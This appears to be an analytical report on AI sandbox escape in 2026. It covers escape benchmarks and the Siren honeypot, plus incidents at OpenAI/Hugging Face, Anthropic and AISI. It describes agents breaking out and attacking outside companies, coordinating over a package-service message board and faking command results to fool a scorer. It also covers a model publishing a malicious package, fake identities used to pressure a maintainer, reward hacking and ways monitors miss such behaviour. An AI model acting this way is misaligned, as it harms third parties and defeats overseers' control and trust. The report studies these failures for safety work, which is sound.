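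Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once, and Marchand and colleagues concluded that it "saturates" the benchmark, which can no longer measure how much better the next model is. Mythos Preview was announced only four and a half months after the release of Opus 4.5. A token limit 40 times higher may explain part of the improvement. But the three other new models had the same limit and failed in about a third of their attempts, so the limit doesn't explain why Mythos Preview did better than them.

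In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, the agent's attack crashed its own sandbox, making it stop responding. Marchand and colleagues count crashes as failures because a crash in real use would attract attention and leave the agent unable to act. That is reasonable for a test of escape, but a crash can still do damage. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), an account of the sandboxes that the company DeepSeek uses for training, describes an agent looking for answers to its task that tried to get around the controls on protected files. The attempt failed but corrupted the file system, forcing it to shut down.

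Marchand and colleagues recommend that developers treat an ordinary container as insufficient by default. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, whose guidance they cite, regards a virtual machine as the bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove privileges the program doesn't need. SandboxEscapeBench did not test whether models can break out of virtual machines, and it had no monitoring that an agent needed to evade. Its scores therefore don't measure how likely a model is to escape from a well-defended system.

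### What Mythos Preview did after it got out

Anthropic reported a more complicated test in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A simulated user told an earlier version of the model to try to escape from a secured sandbox computer and find a way to message a researcher. The computer was supposed to reach only a few chosen services. The model gained broad internet access and emailed the researcher.

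Up to that point, it had done what it was told. Then, without being asked, it posted details of its method on several hard-to-find but public websites, apparently to demonstrate its success.

Escaping was the assigned task, so the escape is evidence only of the model's ability. The posts are evidence about its tendencies, and they seem more worrying because a published method might help someone else get out of a similar sandbox. A single run can't show how often the model would make such posts, and Anthropic changed the model's training before release.

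The model ran on a separate system from the computer it escaped. It did not show that it could reach its own weights or Anthropic's internal systems, so Anthropic does not consider this a full escape from containment.

Anthropic thought that the earlier versions' worst behaviour came from trying to finish tasks by unacceptable means, not from a hidden goal. It also admitted that its automated tests had not clearly shown beforehand how serious such behaviour could be, because they couldn't easily imitate long sessions on networked computers.

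### Will a model go out unasked?

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, November 2026) presented a test of this kind of behaviour. Siren gives an agent a routine programming or maintenance job in one of 26 deliberately weakened sandboxes and places something outside the sandbox that would help finish the job. This bait may be a password, a file or an imitation of an internet service. The instructions never ask or permit the agent to leave, though some mention a deadline or the consequences of failure. Anthropic now runs Siren on new Claude models before deployment.

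The combinations make more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, which six Claude models faced without the safeguards of the released products (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*). The sandboxes include containers and virtual machines, all of which run inside a hardened outer sandbox (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*).

Siren distinguishes between reaching outside, using what is there, and "misaligned use", which means using it in a way no reasonable reading of the task allows. Claude Mythos 5.2 and the three Claude 5.5 models reached outside, or tried to, in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios. Their rate of misaligned use was 0.6 to 1.6 percent, or roughly 10 to 27 scenarios per model. Among older models, the rate was 12.7 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8 percent for Mythos 5.

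Someone judging the model's character will care most about the rate of misaligned use, since an agent that finds a gap in a boundary and doesn't exploit it has done little wrong. Someone building a box should pay more attention to the 21 to 32 percent of scenarios in which the agent tested a boundary that the builder wanted it to stay behind, because a box is supposed to work whatever the AI's intentions are.

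The wording of the task affected the results more than pressure did. Faisal reports that removing the deadlines and warnings about cost changed the rate of reaching outside by at most 6 percentage points. Removing text that gave the agent broad authority over its machine or told it to search thoroughly lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. This suggests the agents often went outside because they took a broad instruction as permission.

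If so, clearer instructions should help, and they did. The researchers told the agents what type of sandbox they were in and gave them six rules, including one to stop and say so when a task needed something they had not been given. All six models became 68 to 96 percent less likely to reach outside the sandbox. Giving the agents a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox, as an alternative to exploiting them or abandoning the job, reduced the rate by 7 to 33 percentage points.

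When the researchers combined the rules and the reporting tool with Claude Code's automatic mode, in which a second model checks each action, the models reached outside in at most 3.7 percent of scenarios. Five models had no misaligned uses, and Mythos 5 had a rate of 0.1 percent.

Faisal concludes that clear rules "do more than any wall". Siren can't support this conclusion, because its designers weakened all the walls. Rules also work only on a model that is inclined to follow them. 杨 reports that Anthropic cautions that these measures do not replace configuring a sandbox properly and fixing its flaws.

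Rules can also make an agent too cautious. *ClawsBench* (2026) gave six models office work in simulated workspaces. In one set-up, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused 39 runs after it read a warning message as an order to stop. In another, it carried on after seeing the same warning. Siren covers only Claude, but all six models in ClawsBench probed the software that ran the test, which suggests that the tendency to explore is not unique to Anthropic's models. Probing is a looser category than reaching outside, so the two tests' figures are not comparable.

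### Why did the newer models do better?

Anthropic isn't sure of the cause. In a Wired interview excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026), O'Rahilly said the company had added training on respecting boundaries, which might be a main cause. The models also reason about whether to give in to temptation, so greater intelligence may help.

In an earlier experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in later simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, all of them imaginary. Neither the same model before this training nor several public Claude models behaved as badly. A model's tendency to leave its box can therefore change during training, so a developer can't assume that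 a good result for one version holds for the next.

The newer models may also be better at noticing that Siren is a test. In *When an agent can escape*, the blogger claudenews (2026) attributes this caveat to Anthropic and worries that models may be learning the benchmark and not the principle. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic analysed Mythos Preview's internal activity during its main behavioural tests and found signs in about 29 percent of transcripts that the model privately considered whether it was in a test.

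But test awareness could bias the results in either direction. O'Rahilly told Wired that in other experiments, Claude behaved more responsibly when it thought a situation was real. If that also holds in Siren, the test would overstate the problem, because a model that recognizes the scenario as fake might treat the bait as part of a game. A second Anthropic test, with more than 1,800 scenarios, showed a similar improvement. Mythos 5 used outside material in 39 percent of them and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. This makes it less likely that the models had only adapted to Siren's scenarios, though test awareness could affect both results.

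Anthropic also says that Siren's percentages don't measure how likely an escape is in ordinary use. Every scenario contains a gap and a reason to use it, while most real sessions probably have neither. The rates are more useful for comparing models and instructions under the same conditions.

### Does a particular box hold?

SandboxEscapeBench tests whether a model can escape from a sandbox that is known to have a flaw. The builder of a real box has already repaired every flaw they know about, and wants to know whether any remain and whether the model could find one. Mythos Preview's perfect record doesn't show that it could escape from a fully repaired virtual machine. A model that scored zero might still get out of a real box if it had an easier flaw than any in the test.

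Marchand and colleagues deliberately left out unknown flaws, because a fixed set of known ones makes scores comparable over time. They meant each sandbox to have exactly one way out, but during development models found four others that they hadn't planned. They learned about these only because they read the records of successful attempts.

After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic searched the records of its recent internal evaluations. It found no case in which a model had broken through its sandbox tooling's boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, but none of these had compromised an outside system.

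The obvious test is to let a capable model attack the actual sandbox. Anthropic now asks organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to do this before a hacking evaluation. The model first looks for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. It has instructions to stop and report if it gets out. Mythos Preview's public posts are a good reason to include that instruction, and to remove internet access in case the model ignores it.

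A model's failure to escape in one such test is fairly weak evidence that the box is secure. An evaluation may involve thousands of runs, each giving a model another chance to escape, so Anthropic recommends testing the box at length beforehand. The token limit matters for the same reason, since a box that has withstood attempts of 2.5 million tokens has not been tested against the kind of attack that a 100-million-token run allows.

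Engineers can plant flaws in copies of their box to check how well the attacking model finds them. Suppose they plant 20 and the model finds 18. If the real box has a flaw that is about as hard to find, the model has a 10 percent chance of missing it. Engineers who initially thought there was a 50 percent chance of such a flaw could lower their estimate to about 9 percent if the model finds nothing in the real box. If the model had found only 10 of the planted flaws, they could lower it only to 33 percent. The calculation is optimistic because people can plant only the kinds of flaw they know about.

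Tests of sandbox escape also rely on the model trying to escape. A misaligned model that found a flaw might hide it to use later. Testing with models from different developers, as well as human experts, would reduce this problem.

People already attack the boxes around commercial agents. Rashidi describes a new category at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a contest that pays for previously unknown security flaws. Entrants attacked three programming agents, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, and demonstrated vulnerabilities in all of them. The entrants were outsiders trying to exploit an agent through a web page or file it would read, so the contest didn't test whether the agent could get out by itself. It did test real products, though, with flaws that nobody had planted.

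A test of sandbox escape has to cover everything the agent can reach, including package services and proxies. It also has to define successful containment, because a sandbox may stop an agent from acting outside it and still let the agent learn about the outside. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, for example, OpenClaw identified the institute from inside its sandbox.

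Test results go out of date because both the software and the models change. AISI calls ongoing evaluation of models' ability to break out "essential" for keeping sandboxes secure. For a sandbox in actual use, that would mean a full test attack with each new model and after each significant change to the software. A simpler automatic check could confirm before every run that the sandbox is still closed where it should be. Anthropic requires such a check for hacking evaluations, and it would have caught the open internet connection behind the incidents the company reported in July.

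### How strong does the box have to be?

Cyber ability determines how strong a box must be, and propensity determines how often the model will try to get out. Suppose a company runs a million sessions a day and its model tries to leave in one out of 10,000, which is 100 attempts a day, or 36,500 a year. To expect no more than one escape a year, its box can fail in at most one of 36,500 attempts. If clear rules cut the attempts by 96 percent, as they did for the most responsive model in Siren, the box could fail in one of 1,460 attempts and still meet that target.

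A general hacking score is a poor guide to whether a given box meets such a standard. Claude Opus 4.6 solved less than 2 percent of ExploitGym but succeeded in about two thirds of its attempts at SandboxEscapeBench. Many of SandboxEscapeBench's containers are easier targets because they have only a bad setting or a flaw with a published method of attack. A company that looked only at the ExploitGym score might think an ordinary container would contain Opus 4.6. The relevant score comes from a test of weaknesses like those the box may have.

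A better-behaved model can still pose more risk if it is more capable. Anthropic found that every version of Mythos Preview it had used seemed less inclined to misbehave than Opus 4.6, but that the early versions still posed more risk because they could do more and people trusted them with more. The system card compares this to a skilled climbing guide, who may be more careful than a novice but still take clients to more dangerous places.

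Multiplying the two factors also hides a difference between them. A hole stays in the box until someone repairs it, so escapes are not independent accidents. Suppose the model finds an existing hole in one of every 200 attempts. At 100 attempts a day, the first escape comes after about two days on average, and at four a day it comes after about 50. Reducing the number of attempts has delayed the escape by about seven weeks. If a better model found the hole every time, the first escape would come after about a quarter of an hour at the higher rate and six hours at the lower one.

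The weaker model fails about 199 times before its first success, and any of those failures could alert the company if someone is watching. With the stronger model, there is no such warning. A company therefore can't rely on seeing failed attempts first, and has to look for holes in the box before it puts a highly capable model inside.

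## What happened when models left their test environments in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed within two weeks of each other that models in hacking tests had acted against real organisations or people. OpenAI's models broke through a box that the company had built to keep them off the internet. Anthropic's models could reach the internet because a connection was open by mistake, and AISI had given its models access on purpose. Only the OpenAI case is therefore evidence that models can break out of containment.

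### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July, but the behaviour behind it first appeared in training two months earlier. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files stored online. The task was impossible because the agent had no internet access, which OpenAI says was unintentional. The agent spent a long time looking for a solution and tried unsuccessfully to get online through the package service, one of the few tools it had. On 12 May, another agent needed a missing file and left a note in the package service in case some other agent had a copy. More agents found notes like this and added their own, using the package service as a message board.

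By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, partly through information from the board. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the board and some of the forbidden internet access.

A month later, on 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test, in which agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, and advised that the test didn't need to stop. Agents had gained administrator rights over the package service the day before.

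On 4 July, the agents sent the service so much traffic that it went down. This time OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. But the people leading the response didn't know the board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new board the next day.

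The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that OpenAI had a chance to act in late May, late June and early July, and each time the tests continued or soon restarted.

When the tests restarted in July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. The agents were warned in their instructions that an attack through anything but the assigned flaw would fail. Most of the trouble came from a research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that it had never intended to release this model and had since deactivated and encrypted it.

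Between 10 and 13 July, agents got into Hugging Face's systems using previously unknown flaws and login credentials they had found exposed on the public internet. They ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code in one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

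Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Meanwhile, agents were attacking OpenAI's research network. On 19 July, agents running a different research model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator rights. An alert that day led OpenAI's staff to investigate, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. The two companies realised only then that they were probably investigating the same attack. On 21 July, OpenAI announced its part in the attack.

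### Impossible tasks and an imaginary judge

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Some of those 198 probably can't be solved in the intended way. The unsolved tasks make up 22 percent of the benchmark, but OpenAI found that they accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the July message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason longer.

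OpenAI invited outside researchers to study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Among agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were running the research model, and the rest GPT-5.6 Sol.

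Hundreds of agents attacked another company largely to learn how to fool a second AI that they expected to check their methods. They had read the ExploitGym paper, in which a second AI did this, and expected OpenAI to do the same. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the correct flags, which they had worked out how to produce for any task within hours of setting up the new board.

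Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They found that 97 showed an interest in how the scoring worked or in getting access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents or the group. (An AI sorted the motives, and the researchers didn't have time to check its work in detail.)

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted that it had no permission to harm real infrastructure and paused. Another then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. The group also persuaded some agents to sacrifice their own chances for experiments that might help the rest. But a few withdrew after reading the board, and some tried to stop others from moving private data.

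The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. At least 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked command results. The fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious trials, and the agents' written reasoning suggests that the fakes were meant to deceive the automated scorer, not people. Still, a technique that fools a scorer could also fool a person who relies on the same records.

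Wijk and colleagues investigated about 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it was often biased towards whichever agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but Wijk and colleagues stated that they had disclosed any important removals. They did not investigate OpenAI's safeguards or how the behaviour arose in training.

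### Why didn't OpenAI stop it sooner?

OpenAI already monitored its models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal programming work, but not in these hacking tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring of this kind of behaviour. Alerts also help only if someone acts on them. On 27 June, staff received an alert from a different tool, correctly identified what the agents were doing, and let the test continue. OpenAI's new rule about pausing work after a severe alert addresses this problem more directly than a better detector would.

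The agents also ran without the instructions and controls that OpenAI puts around its commercial products. In later experiments, using those instructions and controls made a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during an ExploitGym task. These measures don't change the model's weights, so the result suggests that the model's behaviour depended heavily on how OpenAI had set up the test.

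Training had made the problem worse by sometimes teaching the model that leaving the permitted route earned rewards. OpenAI reviewed its records and found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that some were rewarded for it. One agent that had to recreate a hidden program found a way to copy the original instead and received full credit.

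There is a good case both that the sandbox was badly built and that the models were misaligned. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and the agents got out through flaws that weren't publicly known, so the escape wasn't simply due to carelessness. But thousands of agents shared a service that had its own internet connection, and OpenAI kept that arrangement after agents had abused it in May, June and early July. A better design would probably have protected Hugging Face, but it wouldn't have corrected the behaviour of the hundreds of agents that carried on with the attack, many of which recognised it as unauthorised.

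OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, long runs and messages from other agents. This is hard to reconcile with what happened in May, when different agents on quite different tasks had gone through much the same sequence. They couldn't complete a task, turned to the package service, and found each other there.

### Anthropic and the open connection

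OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have had internet access. The company began the search on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and had identified three incidents by 24 July. The incidents involved six runs, all in environments built by Irregular, which makes such tests.

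In each case, Claude had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Claude had no instructions about which systems were off limits.

The most serious damage came from four runs with Claude Opus 4.7. The model couldn't get the flag from its fictional target, searched more widely, and found a real company with almost the same name. It broke in and gained access to several hundred rows of the company's data. In one run it also deleted a user's account. In all four runs the model recognised at some point that the system was real but continued.

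Claude Mythos 5 tried to win by publishing a malicious software package on PyPI, the public collection from which programmers install most Python software. It needed an email address to register and thought it needed a phone number to get one, so it spent hundreds of steps trying to obtain a number, including looking for money to pay for it. The package was public for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. Anthropic now believes that all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. One of these systems leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter the company's database.

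A test environment automatically shut down an internal research model's target after 24 hours. The model searched for the target, scanned about 9,000 other addresses and broke into an unrelated company's systems. Late in the run, it identified the company as real and stopped.

The Claude models reached places that Anthropic had meant to keep them away from. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that they "broke out" of a supposedly isolated environment, but there was no working barrier to the internet for them to break. In the two cases where Anthropic had managed to contact the affected organisations by the end of July, the organisations hadn't noticed.

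Anthropic initially concluded, on 30 July, that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs a test.) Claude had acted on false information from its developers. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself.

A fourth incident, which the first search had missed, came to light in August while Anthropic was collecting transcripts for METR to review. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work because of a fault in the harness. It tried seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it reached a machine belonging to an outside organisation, gained administrator access and read one person's private information.

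Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

### Why Anthropic changed its mind

By September, Anthropic no longer thought the models had simply been misinformed. In July, it had largely accepted their written statements that they were in a simulation as evidence of what they believed. In its later assessment, Anthropic said it should have avoided such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It now faulted the models for biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and for recklessness, which means pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

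The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the results it had received from its commands, one at a time, and the copies judged 79 percent of them to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence as real only three times. It could tell real systems from simulated ones, but mostly failed to do so after many steps of treating everything as a simulation.

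The researchers also replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, and added signs that the internet was real. Statements that the target might be real appeared in the model's output in about 88 percent of these replays, up from about 11 percent without the signs. But the model went ahead about 45 percent of the time either way. If it had gone ahead only because it honestly mistook the real internet for a simulation, the signs should have made more difference.

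The model's beliefs did affect its behavior, though. When the researchers inserted an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never went ahead with the original upload, although in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish the package instead. So it was willing to attack a target that was probably real, but not one that was certainly real.

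Reminders became less effective within three steps. A message telling the model to touch only the systems named in its task stopped it 90 percent of the time when sent immediately before the model's next step, and 40 percent of the time when sent three steps earlier.

The research model's good behaviour was partly luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays. If every ten actions gave it the same independent chance of stopping, it would have had about a 43 percent chance of stopping within 100 actions. If it tended to make the same decision each time, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

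A small change to the instructions had a much larger effect. When researchers told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had broken, and gave it a command for doing so, it gave up in every replay within four steps of discovering that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6, which tried to quit eight times, might also have harmed nobody if the command to quit had worked. These are good reasons to blame the set-up at least partly for what happened.

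Opus 4.7 had a different problem. When researchers interrupted its runs to question it, it identified the company as real 89 percent of the time, but 75 percent of the time it also claimed permission to attack, reasoning that it could reach the company from the exercise and that the names matched. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which it engaged with the company from about 69 to 23 percent, and most of the remaining engagement was only reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut the share to zero. The model seems to have followed stated limits, but it hardly ever checked whether there were any.

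All of these replays start partway through a run that has already gone wrong, and Anthropic used AI graders to score them, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity and found weak signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down. Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive.

Newer models did better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, but still not well. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so it's hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

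The Mythos 5 incident exposed a weakness in one kind of monitoring that a box might rely on. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event. The monitor would have missed the incident because it concluded from the reasoning that no real system was involved. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was trying to evade oversight. Other monitors, which block harmful actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

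Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. It has added that Claude should behave properly even when other protections fail, a point played down in the July verdict. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks.

### AISI and the deliberate connection

Anthropic distinguishes these incidents from one at AISI, where nobody had misconfigured the internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve challenges in two simulated computer networks. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems. The agents had internet access so they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' hacking filters.

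On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving one of the test systems. Within about an hour, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. When they reviewed the transcripts, they found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so these rates are a poor guide to how often either model would do this elsewhere.

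That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code. In related attempts, it sent messages and files to real people, hoping that they or their AI programming tools would run harmful code. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found the messages and reused its accounts.

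AISI found no real-world harm, but it thought that in several cases an alert person, rather than a technical barrier, had narrowly prevented it. AISI has since searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

No agent tried to break out of the sandbox, which worked as AISI had configured it. AISI had wrongly judged that open internet access was an acceptable risk. It says this judgement was reasonable for earlier models, but that it didn't reconsider soon enough.

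Mistakes in the test also contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to think it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. The faulty prompt can't be the full explanation, because the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because this hadn't previously seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

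Stronger containment with the same permissions wouldn't have helped here. The model invented people to deceive a stranger, which is hard to excuse as a misunderstanding of the rules. Its best defence is that it may have thought the stranger was fictional. AISI's evidence on this is mixed, and the Mythos 5 replays at Anthropic suggest that a model's statements about what is real shouldn't be treated as conclusive.

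### Does this happen only in hacking tests?

All of these tests told the model to attack something, and Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But models may not need hacking instructions to behave this way. The OpenAI agent that tried to get online in May was filling in a spreadsheet. Another agent, in training, had to set a particular time on a post on a practice social media site. The site's controls didn't allow this, so the agent took over the machine it was working on to change the time, and received a reward for doing so. Another OpenAI case, in August, began with a task to build a website. Siren also gives models routine jobs, and some of them still reach outside their test environments.

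These cases are milder than the attack on Hugging Face but, as in that attack, the agent couldn't finish its task by the permitted route, or thought it couldn't. Missing files and broken tools are common in ordinary work, so it would be safer to assume that any long-running agent will sometimes be in this position than to treat it as peculiar to hacking tests.

### Was it the isolation or the models?

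The investigators of the Hugging Face attack have tended to focus on the models. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Cotra's personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* calls the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one people will get. OpenAI also uses the phrase "warning shot", but its remedies include at least as much work on isolation and monitoring as on the models' training.

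In most of the incidents, either proper isolation or a model that stopped at the limits of its task would have been enough to prevent the attack, so the failure of one doesn't excuse the failure of the other. Proper isolation would have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face and Anthropic's models off the internet. At AISI, the isolation would have had to be stricter than the people running the test wanted. If the models had stopped at the limits of their tasks, none of the attacks would have happened, even with the same isolation.

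How far the set-up or the model was at fault still differs from case to case. The set-up seems most to blame for what happened with the early version of Opus 4.6, which had a broken target, an open connection and no way to quit. Mythos 5's own behaviour was more to blame, because it kept going after receiving strong evidence that its targets were real, and it behaved badly in two separately designed tests. At OpenAI, the attack was not stopped even though people had seen the warning signs and many agents had detected that they were out of bounds.

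Failures of isolation are also easier to repair than failures in the models. An engineer can close an open connection in an afternoon and check that it is closed, but there is not yet a comparable way to check that a model has lost its tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how severe that tendency was in Mythos 5. This is a reason to fix the isolation first, even for people who think the models are the deeper problem.

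| Incident | Was there a working box? | Was attacking part of the task? | Were product safeguards on? | What failed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, spreadsheet task (May) | Yes, and it held against this attempt | No | Not reported for this run | The task was impossible, and the agent tried to get out |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face (July) | Yes, until agents broke through it | Yes, but only against an assigned target machine | No | Isolation, monitoring, the response to early warnings, and the models' behaviour |
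| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 (January) | No, the internet was open by mistake | Yes, against a fictional target | No | The set-up, including the command for quitting, and the model's lack of care about whom it attacked |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | No, the internet was open by mistake | Yes, against a fictional target | No | The set-up, and the model's assumption that it had permission |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | No, the internet was open by mistake | Yes, against a fictional target | No | The set-up, and the model's biased reasoning and recklessness |
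| Anthropic, research model | No, the internet was open by mistake | Yes, against a fictional target | No | The set-up, and the model's biased reasoning, although it eventually stopped |
| AISI (July) | Yes, but it allowed internet access on purpose | Yes, inside a simulated network | No, the hacking filters were off | The decision to allow open access, some of the prompts, and the models' conduct towards real people |

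## Is an imperfect box worth relying on?

The incidents of 2026 make it hard to claim that today's boxes are reliable. A box that sometimes fails can still prevent a lot of harm, as long as people know roughly how often it fails and don't take extra risks because they have it. People disagree about whether developers can meet either condition.

### Reasons to use one anyway

A box is most valuable to a developer who doesn't know a model's goals. Suppose a new model has a 5 percent chance of attempting something disastrous, and the box stops nine attempts out of ten. The chance of disaster falls from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, even though nobody has learned anything about those goals. Better training might achieve the same reduction, but the developer would have no reliable way to confirm it.

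Partly fixing a box also has some value. If engineers halve the share of escape attempts that succeed, they halve the expected number of escapes. Partial fixes help most against a model that finds holes by chance. A model that searches thoroughly will use whichever hole is left, so closing one of two holes may only delay it.

A tighter box can still reduce the damage a model does once it is out. Anthropic treats the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do as separate parts of the risk. In its experience, training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, while the possible damage keeps growing as models become more capable and get more access. Limiting what a model can access caps that damage.

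Boxes can also make testing safer. To learn how a model handles a dangerous opportunity, developers have to offer it something that looks like one. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, compares AI with other complex machines, most of which failed in their first tests. The space shuttle was a rare exception, and even its 25th flight ended in disaster. Aviation and nuclear power became safer because engineers studied many small accidents, and a good box would let AI developers have small accidents to study too. But a test can also cause the disaster it was meant to prevent, as when the Chernobyl reactor exploded during a test that simulated an accident.

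A box that will eventually fail may hold long enough to be useful. The people running it can use that time to repair weaknesses, study the model or warn those at risk. Limiting who can use a model can provide time in much the same way. In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the damage it could do, and expected to release similar models more widely once defenders had strengthened important systems.

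### How small risks add up

The failure rate a developer can accept depends on how often people use the box. Suppose a box has a 0.1 percent chance of failing in any one session, and the sessions are independent. Over 1,000 sessions, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

| Chance of failure per session | In 100 sessions | In 1,000 sessions | In 10,000 sessions |
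|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

A company that runs a million sessions a day gets through 10,000 of them in about a quarter of an hour.

Real sessions aren't fully independent, which greatly changes the result. At the other extreme, the 0.1 percent could be the chance that the box has a permanent hole through which the AI escapes every time. The chance of any failure in 1,000 sessions would then be only 0.1 percent, but all 1,000 sessions would fail if the hole existed. The expected number of failures is one in both cases. A developer who could survive a few small failures but not a large one has reason to prefer the box with independent failures, while one for whom a single failure would be a disaster has reason to prefer the box with a small chance of a permanent hole.

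Anthropic has published figures in which a model's own defences looked nearly perfect against a single attempt but were much weaker against a persistent attacker. On a benchmark of attacks that try to hijack an agent with hidden instructions, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1 percent of single attempts. When they had 100 attempts and could adapt, they succeeded in 5 to 6 percent of cases, about fifty times as often. If the attempts had been independent, each with exactly a 0.1 percent chance of success, attackers would have succeeded in 9.5 percent of cases. The actual figure may be lower because some targets resist every attempt while others give way easily, though rounding could also explain the difference.

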